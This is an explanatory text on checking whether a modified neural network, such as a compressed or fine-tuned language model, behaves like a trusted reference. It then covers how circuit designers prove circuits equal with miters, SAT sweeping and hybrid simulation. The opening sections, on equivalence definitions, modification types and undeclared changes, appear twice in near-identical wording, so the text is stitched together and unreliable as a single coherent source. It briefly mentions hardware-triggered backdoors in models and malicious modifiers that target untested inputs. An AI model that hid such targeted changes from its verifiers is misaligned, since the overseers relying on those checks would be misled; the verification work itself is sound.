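# Checking that a modified neural network behaves like a trusted reference

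## What is compared, and what counts as the same behavior

Equivalence checking of neural networks means deciding whether two networks behave the same way on the same inputs. It is usually needed when someone trusts one network and then gets a changed version of it, such as a smaller one that runs on cheaper hardware or one that a supplier has trained further. Chip designers have the same problem when they optimize a circuit, and compiler writers have it when they translate a program. The problem is harder for neural networks in one respect because, as Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognize a cat or to translate English into Hindi, so there is no specification to check such a network against. A network that people already trust can serve as the specification instead.

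The trusted network is the *reference*, and the network derived from it is the *modified copy*. In November 2025, Multiverse Computing released a modified copy of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). According to the company's *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025), its engineers cut more than 300 billion parameters, removed the ones that made the model evade questions about topics such as Tiananmen Square, and restored the remaining network's accuracy with a "healing process". The company also said that the safety filters remained intact and that accuracy on six benchmarks had hardly dropped.

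The new answers on political topics are a *declared change*, meaning a difference that the modifier announced in advance, along with the inputs it applies to. Any other difference from the original R1 is an *undeclared change*. A customer who spent months testing R1 and wants to switch to the modified model needs to know whether it has any undeclared changes.

### What a network computes

A network is a stack of layers in which the output of one layer is the input to the next. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a function that takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix A of *weights*, adds a list b of constants and applies an activation function to the result. The most common activation function in work on verification is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

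Bollig gives two tiny networks that each have two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. One computes exactly the larger of its two inputs, as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). The other has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, and it is hard to tell from these what it does. It returns 3.049 for the input (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), so it is also roughly a maximum function. The two networks behave similarly although their weights look quite different unit by unit, so comparing weights is a poor substitute for comparing behavior.

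When a network chooses among several answers, its last layer produces one score per answer. These scores are the *logits*. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In a language model, the possible answers are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, often after dividing all logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature below one makes the likely tokens even more likely.

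### Three kinds of modification

Some modifications leave the weights alone and change only the software or hardware that runs them. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) frames the problem as checking whether two implementations compute the same function. Sometimes they differ. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of degraded answers, and InfoQ (2025) reports that the company found three separate bugs, in places such as the routing logic and the compilation pipeline. The result of a comparison also depends on how much of the surrounding system it includes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a later round of complaints to three changes in the company's coding tool and related products. The interface through which developers call the models directly was unaffected, so a comparison made through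 it would have found nothing wrong.

Compression is meant to change a network's weights without changing its behavior. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, typically 2 to 8 instead of 16. Pruning sets weights to zero or deletes whole parts of the network. Engineers often train the compressed network a little more to correct the errors that compression introduces.

Behavior edits change the weights to make the model behave differently. The usual method is fine-tuning, which continues the training on new examples. Multiverse Computing's R1 is both a compression and a behavior edit. If it were only compressed, any difference from the original would be suspect, but here the customer must first separate the differences the supplier promised from the rest.

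Undeclared changes can be accidental or deliberate. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) summarizes work by Proskurina and colleagues in which 4-bit quantization disproportionately harmed performance on questions where the full model already had low confidence. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Almeida Felicio (2026) measured 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 open models and found that ordinary compression disturbs the gap between the two leading tokens much as random noise does, shrinking it about as often as widening it. Accidental damage of this kind will show up in a decent sample of ordinary inputs. A malicious modifier, however, chooses which inputs are affected and has good reason to pick ones that the customer's tests don't contain. Unchanged weights don't rule out malice either. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes models prepared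 in advance so that the same weights give conflicting predictions for a selected input on different hardware.

### Four meanings of "the same"

Here, f is the reference network, g is the modified copy, and X is the set of inputs on which they are compared. An *equivalence relation* is the rule for when f(x) and g(x) count as the same. A *counterexample* is an input x in X for which they don't. Four such rules matter for neural networks.

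**Bitwise equality** requires f(x) and g(x) to agree in every bit, for every x in X. It is sensible only when the weights are unchanged, and even then rounding in computer arithmetic often makes the outputs differ.

**Epsilon-equivalence** allows small numerical differences:

‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε for every x in X

The bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of the difference, and what the claim means depends on which norm is used. If a network has 100 outputs and each is off by 0.01, the largest gap is 0.01 but the sum of the gaps is 1.

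**Top-1 equivalence** ignores the numbers and requires the same winner:

argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x) = argmaxᵢ gᵢ(x) for every x in X

where argmax gives the position of the largest output. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, recommend epsilon-equivalence for networks that predict a quantity and Top-1 equivalence for networks that pick a category. A tie for first place needs a rule of its own, which sounds like a technicality but isn't one for language models: with 16-bit arithmetic, Almeida Felicio found exact ties between the two leading tokens at a median of 1.16% of greedy steps, and at 6.21% in the worst case. A weaker variant, delta-Top-1 equivalence, requires the same winner only where the reference's confidence is at least delta.

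**Closeness of distributions** is the natural requirement for models that sample, since there the runners-up get picked too. With p and q for the two models' next-token probabilities, there are two common measures:

total variation = ½ Σᵥ |p(v) − q(v)|

KL divergence = Σᵥ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

The sums run over all tokens v. A total variation of 0.02 means that one can pair the two models' random draws so that they pick different tokens only 2% of the time. KL divergence grows very large when the copy gives almost no probability to a token that the reference uses fairly often. One can turn either measure into an equivalence relation by requiring it to stay under a set limit for every x in X.

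These rules really do disagree with one another. The table shows three made-up cases with two possible answers each.

| Logits of the reference | Logits of the copy | Largest logit gap | Same winner? | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.04, 0) | (0, 0.04) | 0.04 | no | 0.02 |
| (2, 1) | (20, 10) | 18 | yes | 0.27 |
| (2, 1) | (7, 6) | 5 | yes | 0 |

In the top row, the probabilities change from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), which reverses the decision even though each probability moves by only 0.02. In the middle row, the copy multiplies all logits by ten. The top answer stays the same on every input, so Top-1 equivalence holds, but epsilon-equivalence fails for any reasonable epsilon. Sampling changes as well, with the second answer going from about 27% of draws in the reference to about one in 22,000 in the copy. In the bottom row, the copy adds 5 to both logits, which softmax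 cancels out. Users cannot distinguish the two models, but a check of epsilon-equivalence on the logits would reject the copy. A claim of epsilon-equivalence therefore has to specify whether it concerns logits or probabilities.

Temperature matters in the same way for claims about distributions. At temperature 0.1, the total variation in the top row rises from 0.02 to about 0.20, while the most probable outputs stay the same.

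One proven result links the distributional measure to the decision. Almeida Felicio shows that if the winning token changes, the total variation at that point is at least half the reference's margin, which is the difference in probability between its two leading tokens. This is because the old winner's drop in probability and the new winner's rise must add up to at least the margin, and neither can exceed the total variation. A copy that stays within a total variation of 0.05 from the reference can therefore reverse only decisions with a margin of 0.1 or less.

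In practice the two quantities track each other more closely than this bound requires. Across Almeida Felicio's 802 copies, the share of positions where the winning token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) repeated the check on a different type of model and got a median of 0.92 for rounded weights, but found that total variation predicted the share poorly when compression had deleted parts of the network. The two quantities are therefore nearly equal only under certain compression methods, and I'd be wary of assuming the same for fine-tuned models, which Almeida Felicio did not test.

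## What is compared, and what counts as the same behavior

Equivalence checking of neural networks means deciding whether two networks behave the same way when they receive the same inputs. People usually need it when they trust one network and then get a changed version of it, such as a smaller one that runs on cheaper hardware or one that a supplier has trained further. Chip designers have the same problem when they optimize a circuit, as do compiler writers when they translate a program. Neural networks add a difficulty that Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*. Nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognize a cat or translate English into Hindi, so there is no specification to check such a network against. A network that people already trust can serve as the specification instead.

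The trusted network is the *reference*, and the network derived from it is the *modified copy*. In November 2025, Multiverse Computing released a modified copy of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model with 671 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers). According to the company's *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025), its engineers cut more than 300 billion parameters, removed those that made the model evade questions about topics such as Tiananmen Square, and used a "healing process" on the rest to restore the model's accuracy. The company also said that the safety filters remained intact and that accuracy on six benchmarks had hardly dropped.

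The new answers on political topics are a *declared change*, meaning a difference that the modifier announced in advance, together with the inputs it applies to. Any other difference from the original R1 is an *undeclared change*. A customer who spent months testing R1 and now wants to switch to the modified model needs to know whether it has any undeclared changes.

### What a network computes

A network is a stack of layers in which the output of one layer is the input to the next. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a function that multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix A of *weights*, adds a list b of constants and applies an activation function to the result. A common activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

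Bollig gives two tiny networks with the same structure of two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. One computes exactly the larger of its two inputs, as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). The other has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, which make it hard to tell what it does. It returns 3.049 for the input (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), so on these inputs it is also roughly a maximum function. The weights of the two networks look quite different unit by unit, so comparing weights is a poor substitute for comparing behavior.

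When a network chooses among several answers, its last layer produces one score per answer. These scores are the *logits*. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In a language model, the possible answers are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after dividing all logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature below one makes the likely tokens even more likely.

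### Three kinds of modification

Some modifications leave the weights alone and change only the software or hardware that runs them. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) frames the question as whether two implementations compute the same function. Sometimes they don't. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of degraded answers, and InfoQ (2025) reports that the company found three separate bugs, in places such as the routing logic and the compilation pipeline. The result of a comparison also depends on how much of the surrounding system it includes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a later round of complaints to three changes in the company's coding tool and related products. The API that developers use to call the models directly was unaffected, so comparing the models through it would not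 have revealed the problem.

Compression changes a network's weights but is meant to keep its behavior the same. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, typically 2 to 8 instead of the original 16. Pruning sets weights to zero or deletes whole parts of the network. Engineers often train the network a little more afterwards to repair the damage.

Behavior edits change a network's weights in order to change its behavior. The usual method is fine-tuning, which continues the training on new examples. Multiverse Computing's R1 is both a compression and a behavior edit. If it were only a compression, any difference would be suspect, but here the customer must first separate the differences the supplier promised from the rest.

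Undeclared changes can be accidental or deliberate, and the accidental ones follow a pattern. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) summarizes work by Proskurina and colleagues in which the damage from 4-bit quantization fell disproportionately on samples where the full model already had low confidence. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Almeida Felicio (2026) measured 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 open models and found that ordinary compression disturbs the gap between the two leading tokens much as random noise does, shrinking it about as often as widening it. Damage like that will show up in a decent sample of ordinary inputs, but a malicious modifier chooses which inputs to affect and has every reason to pick ones that the customer's tests don't contain. Malicious behavior is also possible when the weights are unchanged. *Hardware-Triggered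 Backdoors* (2026) describes models prepared in advance so that the same weights give conflicting predictions for a selected input on different hardware.

### Four meanings of "the same"

Here f is the reference, g is the modified copy, and X is the set of inputs on which they are compared. An *equivalence relation* is the rule for when f(x) and g(x) count as the same. A *counterexample* is an input in X for which f(x) and g(x) break that rule. Four such rules matter for neural networks.

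*Bitwise equality* requires f(x) and g(x) to agree in every bit for every x in X. This is reasonable to require only when the weights are unchanged, and even then rounding in computer arithmetic often makes the outputs differ.

*Epsilon-equivalence* allows small numerical differences:

‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε for every x in X

The bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of the difference, and the choice of norm is part of the claim. If a network has 100 outputs and each is off by 0.01, the largest single gap is 0.01 but the sum of the gaps is 1.

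*Top-1 equivalence* ignores the numbers and requires the same winner:

argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x) = argmaxᵢ gᵢ(x) for every x in X

where argmax gives the position of the largest output. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, consider epsilon-equivalence the better fit for networks that predict a quantity and Top-1 equivalence for networks that pick a category. A tie for first place needs a rule of its own. That sounds like a technicality, but with 16-bit arithmetic Almeida Felicio found exact ties between the two leading tokens at a median of 1.16% of greedy steps, and at 6.21% in the worst case. A weaker variant, delta-Top-1 equivalence, requires the same winner only where the reference's confidence is at least delta.

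*Closeness of distributions* is the natural requirement for models that sample, since sampling sometimes picks the runners-up. With p and q for the two models' next-token probabilities, there are two common measures:

total variation = ½ Σᵥ |p(v) − q(v)|

KL divergence = Σᵥ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

The sums run over all tokens v. If the total variation is 0.02, the two models' random draws can be paired so that they pick different tokens only 2% of the time. KL divergence grows very large when the copy gives almost no probability to a token that the reference picks fairly often. To turn either measure into an equivalence relation, one sets a limit and requires the measure to stay under it for every x in X.

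The rules can give opposite verdicts on the same pair of models. Here are three made-up cases with two possible answers each.

| Logits of the reference | Logits of the copy | Largest logit gap | Same winner? | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.04, 0) | (0, 0.04) | 0.04 | no | 0.02 |
| (2, 1) | (20, 10) | 18 | yes | 0.27 |
| (2, 1) | (7, 6) | 5 | yes | 0 |

In the top row, the probabilities go from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51). Each changes by only 0.02, but the decision reverses. In the middle row, the copy's logits are ten times the reference's. The winner stays the same on every input, so Top-1 equivalence holds, but epsilon-equivalence fails for any reasonable epsilon. Sampling also changes, because the reference picks the second answer about 27% of the time and the copy picks it about once in 22,000 draws. In the bottom row, the copy adds 5 to both logits, which softmax cancels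 out. No user could tell these two models apart from their answers, but the copy would fail an epsilon-equivalence check on the logits. A claim of epsilon-equivalence therefore has to specify whether it concerns logits or probabilities, and a distributional claim has to specify the temperature. At temperature 0.1, for example, the total variation in the top row rises from 0.02 to about 0.20.

Almeida Felicio proves that if the winning token changes, the total variation at that point is at least half the reference's margin, which is the difference in probability between its two most likely tokens. This is because the old winner's drop in probability and the new winner's rise must add up to at least the margin, and neither can exceed the total variation. A copy whose total variation from the reference stays within 0.05 can therefore change the winning token only where the margin is 0.1 or less.

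In practice the two quantities are more closely related than this bound requires. Across Almeida Felicio's 802 copies, the share of positions where the winning token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) repeated the check on a different type of model and got a median ratio of 0.92 for rounded weights, but found total variation a poor guide to how often the winning token changed when the compression had deleted parts of the network. The near-equality therefore holds for certain compression methods, and it may well fail for fine-tuned models, which Almeida Felicio did not test.

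### Why equal scores are not enough

Suppliers mostly report benchmark accuracy instead of these quantities, but two models can have equal accuracy while answering different questions correctly. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much their correct answers can differ. If the reference answers a fraction a of the questions correctly and the copy a fraction b, the fraction that both answer correctly can lie anywhere between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b). Two models that each score 60% may therefore share all of their correct answers or as few as a third.

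The same arithmetic applies to a later release. Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) gives the modified copy of Qwen a score of 55.07 on IFBench, a test of instruction following, against 58.53 for the original. If these are percentages of the same items, the copy may have lost 3.46% of the items and gained none, or lost 44.93% and gained 41.47%. The second possibility is far-fetched, but the scores alone don't exclude it. A supplier could show which happened by publishing the gains and losses separately, as *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) does for quantized models.

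A count of changed decisions does not measure harm, because changes can raise accuracy as well as lower it. Almeida Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL divergence and nearly the same number of changed tokens on a set of mathematics problems. One had lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other had gained 4.8.

### On which inputs

Each definition contains the phrase "for every x in X", so a claim of equivalence means little unless it specifies X. Albarghouthi calls agreement on every possible input "highly unlikely in practice", and Bollig's two small networks illustrate why. The reference is the exact maximum function, and epsilon is 0.1. With the first input fixed at 4, the copy stays within epsilon when the second input is anywhere from 4 to 53. At 54 the error exceeds epsilon, and it grows by 0.0028 with each further unit, so no epsilon, however large,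 would hold for all inputs.

Most possible inputs are also of no interest. Nearly all combinations of pixels are noise, so Albarghouthi suggests restricting the claim to images that differ only slightly in brightness from those in a chosen finite set. That still covers infinitely many images. For a language model, X might be a list of prompts. If the declared change applies to political topics, X might instead be every text up to a certain length that mentions no political topic.

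Each token a language model produces becomes part of its next input, so after the first disagreement the two models are continuing different texts, and their outputs are no longer responses to the same input. Almeida Felicio avoids this by teacher forcing, which gives both models the reference's text up to each position, even where the copy would have written something else. This isolates the individual decisions but does not show how far the two texts would drift apart if each model continued from its own output.

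When a model goes through several releases, each release should be compared with the original reference as well as with its predecessor. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, note that approximate equivalence need not be transitive. If three successive releases output 0.50, 0.59 and 0.68 on some input, each differs from the one before by less than 0.1, but the last differs from the first by 0.18. Bitwise equality is transitive, and so is Top-1 equivalence under a fixed rule for ties.

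### Sound and complete checkers

A checker takes f, g, X and an equivalence relation, and tries to decide whether the relation holds. It is *sound* if it never certifies a false claim. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every case with either a certificate or a counterexample. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. A program that runs a thousand random inputs and certifies the copy when it finds no disagreement is unsound, because an untested input may be a counterexample. When it does find a disagreement, that result is reliable, since anyone can confirm it by running both models on the same input.

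Many practical checkers are sound but incomplete. They calculate upper bounds on the difference between the two networks, and if those bounds are too loose, they fail to certify an acceptable copy. Soundness depends on how the checker models the network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes the theoretical network, which computes with exact real numbers, from the deployed network, which rounds at every step. A checker that is sound for the theoretical network can still certify a deployed copy that differs too much from the reference.

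## How circuit designers prove two circuits equal

Every wire in a digital circuit carries exactly 0 or 1, so there are no rounding errors and a checker can be both sound and complete. *Clausal Equivalence Sweeping* (Biere, Fazekas and colleagues, 2024) describes such checkers as among the oldest and most successful uses of formal proof in industry. The reference is the circuit as the designers specified it. The modified copy usually comes from a synthesis program that makes the circuit smaller or faster, though engineers also make late changes by hand, called engineering change orders.

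The basic problem is *combinational equivalence checking*, which deals with circuits that have no memory. Their outputs depend only on the current inputs.

### The miter

The checker starts by joining the two circuits into a single circuit called the *miter*. Both circuits receive the same inputs. An XOR gate, which outputs 1 exactly when its two inputs differ, compares each output of the reference with the matching output of the copy. An OR gate combines all the XOR results. If the miter outputs 0 for every input, the circuits are equal, and any input that makes it output 1 is a counterexample. The name presumably comes from the shape of the diagram, since two circuits that converge on an XOR gate look like a bishop's hat (Liew, 2026, *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution*).

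Running the miter on random inputs is easy but proves little. Suppose that two circuits with 32 inputs differ on exactly one of the 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible patterns. A million random patterns will find it with a probability of

1 − (1 − 2⁻³²)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.00023

or about 0.02%. Anyone planting a hardware trojan, a hidden malicious circuit, would pick a rare pattern for this reason. With 32 inputs a computer can still try every pattern, which takes about four minutes with the program that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization*, describe. But each further input doubles the work, so at that rate a circuit with 64 inputs would take more than 30,000 years.

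Circuit checkers instead use a SAT solver, a program that takes a formula over true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none, in which case the formula is *unsatisfiable*. If a formula stating that the miter outputs 1 is unsatisfiable, the circuits are equal. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, and solvers often fail to finish on a large miter. Most of the skill is in shrinking the miter before using the solver to check its output.

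### Gates, inverters and hashing

The checker first rewrites both circuits using only two-input AND gates and inverters. For example, an OR gate a ∨ b becomes ¬(¬a ∧ ¬b), where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

As an example, take two circuits that compute (a XOR b) ∧ c. The reference computes the XOR as (a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (¬a ∧ b), and the copy computes it as (a ∨ b) ∧ ¬(a ∧ b). After the rewriting, each has four AND gates:

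| Reference | Copy |
|---|---|
| f₁ = a ∧ ¬b | g₁ = ¬a ∧ ¬b |
| f₂ = ¬a ∧ b | g₂ = a ∧ b |
| f₃ = ¬f₁ ∧ ¬f₂ | g₃ = ¬g₁ ∧ ¬g₂ |
| f₄ = ¬f₃ ∧ c | g₄ = g₃ ∧ c |

The outputs are f₄ and g₄. The inner signal g₃ is a XOR b, while f₃ is its opposite.

*Structural hashing* removes duplicate gates. Each time the program adds an AND gate, it looks in a table for an existing gate with the same two inputs, in either order, and reuses that gate if there is one. In the example it finds no duplicates, because all eight gates have different inputs. If the copy is identical to the reference, hashing merges everything and the proof is finished. Without hashing, even that case can be hard for a SAT solver. Biere and colleagues tested the solver Kissat on 324 circuits with its own versions of hashing and sweeping switched off. For 28 of them, it failed to prove within 5,000 seconds that the circuit equals an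 identical copy of itself.

### Sweeping from inputs to outputs

To find signals that are equal but built differently, the checker runs the miter on random inputs and records the value of every gate. Here are five rounds for the example:

| a | b | c | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ | g₁ | g₂ | g₃ | g₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
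| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The columns for f₄, g₃ and g₄ are the same, and the column for f₃ is their exact opposite. An inverter turns a signal into its opposite, so all four go into one group of candidates. The simulation has ruled out every other match.

*SAT sweeping* now goes through the gates from the inputs towards the outputs and uses the solver to check each candidate pair. Suppose it takes the reference's gates first. At f₄, it checks whether f₄ is always the opposite of f₃ by having the solver search for an input that makes both 1 or both 0. The solver finds that both are 0 when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. The checker runs this counterexample through the whole miter. Since g₃ is 1 and g₄ is 0 on it, the group splits into two pairs, f₃ with g₃ and f₄ with g₄.

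At g₃, the solver proves that f₃ and g₃ always have opposite values. The checker therefore replaces g₃ with ¬f₃ everywhere. This turns g₄ into ¬f₃ ∧ c, which has the same inputs as f₄, so hashing merges the two outputs without another call to the solver. The miter's XOR gate now compares a signal with itself and always outputs 0, which proves the circuits equal. Trying all eight patterns of the three inputs would have been quicker, but the same steps work on circuits with thousands of inputs.

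A stronger form of hashing makes the solver unnecessary here. The checker in *Robust Boolean Reasoning for Equivalence Checking and Functional Property Verification* (Kuehlmann, Paruthi and colleagues, 2002) looks at each new gate together with the two levels of signals that feed it. It rewrites all small structures that compute the same function into one standard form. The structures it recognizes include those of f₃ and g₃.

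Merging is sound because every replacement computes the same function as the gate it replaces. In *Incremental SAT Library Integration Using Abstract Stobjs*, Swords (2018) used the theorem prover ACL2 to prove this for one sweeping program, assuming the SAT solver has no bugs. If the solver runs out of time on a pair, the program leaves the two gates separate, which may slow the rest of the proof but cannot make it wrong. Only a counterexample at the miter's output shows that the circuits differ, because an inner pair can differ while the circuits' outputs still agree.

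Designers can also avoid trusting the solver by having a separate program check its proofs. In Biere and colleagues' tests on optimized circuits, such a program confirmed 331 of the 335 proofs that the solver Kissat wrote for one set of circuits and all 309 for another.

### How much sweeping helps

Kuehlmann and colleagues give a striking case, a pair of circuits with 97 inputs and with 1,322 and 2,782 gates. Without sweeping, their solver would have had to abandon a line of search and back up about 2.4 million times to prove the pair equal. After a modest sweep it needed to do so only 87 times. (They compared the inner signals with binary decision diagrams, which represent a logical function as a graph, rather than with a SAT solver.)

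It's hard to predict how much sweeping a miter needs, so the checker described in *Improvements to Combinational Equivalence Checking* (Mishchenko, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2006) alternates between methods. The checker, which was built into the public tool ABC, makes a short attempt on the miter's output, simplifies the circuit with local rewriting rules, and then sweeps. If the question is still open, it repeats the cycle with larger limits. It finished each of 18 test miters in 93 seconds or less. A SAT solver alone, given 30 minutes per miter, finished only four, although it was faster than the combined method on two of those.

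The same group also used each counterexample to generate more test patterns. Their program flips one input bit of the counterexample at a time and simulates the resulting patterns. If a new pattern separates other candidate pairs, the program keeps it and flips its bits in turn. On four test circuits, this reduced the number of satisfiable solver calls, which are those that end in a counterexample, by an average of 45%, and the time spent on them by 35%. Mishchenko and colleagues don't know why it works, but they suspect that signals that agree on many random patterns tend to differ on patterns close to a known counterexample. The four test circuits were single circuits, not miters. In a miter of two equal circuits, most candidate pairs are equal, so there are fewer satisfiable calls to avoid.

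For ordinary logic, the problem is now nearly solved in practice. In Biere and colleagues' comparison, a recent version of ABC proved 335 of 341 optimized circuits equal to their originals, and 320 of 324 in a newer set.

### Why multipliers resist

Arithmetic circuits, especially multipliers, are much harder to prove equal. A multiplier computes the AND of each bit of one number with each bit of the other, then adds up the results column by column, as in long multiplication. The additions produce long chains of XOR gates. A SAT solver guesses the value of a signal and deduces others from it, and *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (Zhu, Shi et al., 2026) explains that it can deduce little from XOR gates. A 0 at either input of an AND gate fixes the output, but the output of an XOR gate is unknown until both inputs are known. Two multiplier designs may also add the columns in different orders, so their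 intermediate sums differ and sweeping finds few signals to merge.

Liew reports that on multiplier benchmarks from 2025, Kissat did no better than the twenty-year-old solver MiniSat. Part of the reason is mathematical. When a modern solver proves a formula unsatisfiable, it implicitly builds a proof out of *resolution* steps, each of which derives A ∨ B from A ∨ x and B ∨ ¬x. The solver cannot finish faster than the shortest such proof allows. Liew proved that for the law (xy)z = x(yz) on n-bit numbers, every resolution proof has at least

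2^Ω((n / log n)^(1/4))

steps, where Ω means "at least some constant times" for large n. No improvement in how solvers guess can get around this exponential growth.

The theorem explains only some of the failures. It concerns the associative law rather than the comparison of two designs for a single product. It covers the textbook array and Wallace-tree multipliers but not the Booth design, and its constants are too weak to give a useful bound for 64-bit numbers. In earlier work, Paul Beame and Liew found resolution proofs of the simpler law xy = yx whose size grows only as n⁶ log n. But at 64 bits, n⁶ alone is about 69 billion, and in experiments solvers did not find these proofs even with substantial guidance.

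How a proof divides up the circuit also affects the proof's size. In *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) study proofs that work through a formula in chunks, passing only a summary of what has been proved to the next chunk. They show that a short resolution proof exists when the chunks are simple and the summaries small, and that x + y = y + x in floating-point arithmetic meets these conditions. For some arithmetic miters, however, a badly chosen division makes the summaries exponentially large even though another division gives a short proof. Sweeping can be seen as one way of choosing the division, with the list of merged signals as the summary.

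Chen and colleagues took a more direct route and brought back exhaustive simulation for the parts of a circuit where SAT solvers fail. For the middle output bit of two 16-bit multipliers, which have 32 input bits in all, SAT solvers found no proof in 12 hours, while exhaustive simulation took four minutes. Their program sweeps as usual but chooses a method for each candidate pair by computing

score = log₂(Σ 2^|b|) / N

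where N is the number of inputs that affect the pair, the sum runs over the blocks of connected XOR gates, and |b| is the number of gates in a block. The numerator is a rough estimate of the SAT solver's difficulty, and N measures the cost of trying every pattern. A pair with 32 inputs and one block of 20 XOR gates scores 20/32, or about 0.63. The program simulates when the score is above 0.15 and calls the SAT solver otherwise.

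One industrial miter with 12,499 gates shows why both methods are necessary. After repeated structures were removed, it had 48 candidate pairs. The SAT solver could not settle ten of them within an hour each, but exhaustive simulation settled each in under two and a half minutes. Another sixteen, with 36 or more inputs each, were too large to simulate within an hour, but the SAT solver proved each in less than a hundredth of a second.

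The table gives the results on 50 industrial arithmetic miters, with an hour allowed for each. In all 50, the two circuits were equal, so the test measured the ability to prove equality, not to find bugs.

| Method | Miters proved, of 50 |
|---|---|
| ABC (SAT sweeping) | 25 |
| SAT solver alone, no sweeping | 26 |
| Decision diagrams alone, no sweeping | 23 |
| Hybrid program restricted to SAT | 27 |
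| Hybrid program restricted to simulation | 18 |
| Hybrid program | 45 |

ABC's sweeping thus had no advantage over a plain solver on these circuits. The hybrid program was at least 100 times faster than ABC on 30% of the miters. A parallel version proved 47 miters. On 64 processor cores, it finished one in 76 seconds that the single-core program had not finished in an hour.

Other researchers try to restore the similarity between the two circuits. *ReVEAL* (2025) describes a program that identifies the standard architecture an optimized multiplier came from, then compares the multiplier with a verified template of that architecture so that more of the inner signals match. *FORWORD* (2025) applies sweeping to whole numbers rather than single bits. On AES encryption circuits, this merged about half of the nodes and made the rest of the proof trivial.

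### Circuits with memory

Most chips contain registers, which store a bit until the next clock tick, so the chips' outputs depend on past inputs as well as the current one. Proving that two such circuits always produce the same outputs for the same sequence of inputs is called *sequential equivalence checking*.

If the copy has kept the reference's registers, the checker can reduce the task to a combinational problem. It pairs each register with its counterpart and cuts both circuits open at the registers, so that the stored bits become additional inputs and the bits about to be stored become additional outputs. If paired registers start with equal values, and equal stored values always lead to equal new ones, then the registers stay equal at every tick, and so do the circuits' outputs. One of the microprocessor circuits that Kuehlmann and colleagues checked had 55,096 gates, 2,876 outputs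 and 2,200 registers. The run included 5,076 comparisons, the total number of outputs and registers. These comparisons and 231,232 consistency checks on the circuit's wires took 246 seconds altogether.

The shortcut is sound but incomplete. It treats every combination of stored bits as possible, including those the circuit never reaches, so it may report a counterexample that could not occur in operation.

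Pairing registers also fails when a designer has moved them, a common optimization called retiming. Suppose the reference stores two bits a and b and then computes a ∧ b, while the copy computes the AND first and stores only the result c. The registers no longer pair up, but the relation c = a ∧ b connects them. To use this relation in a proof, the checker has to show that it holds at the start, that each tick preserves it, and that the outputs agree whenever it holds. A relation that meets these conditions is called an *inductive invariant*.

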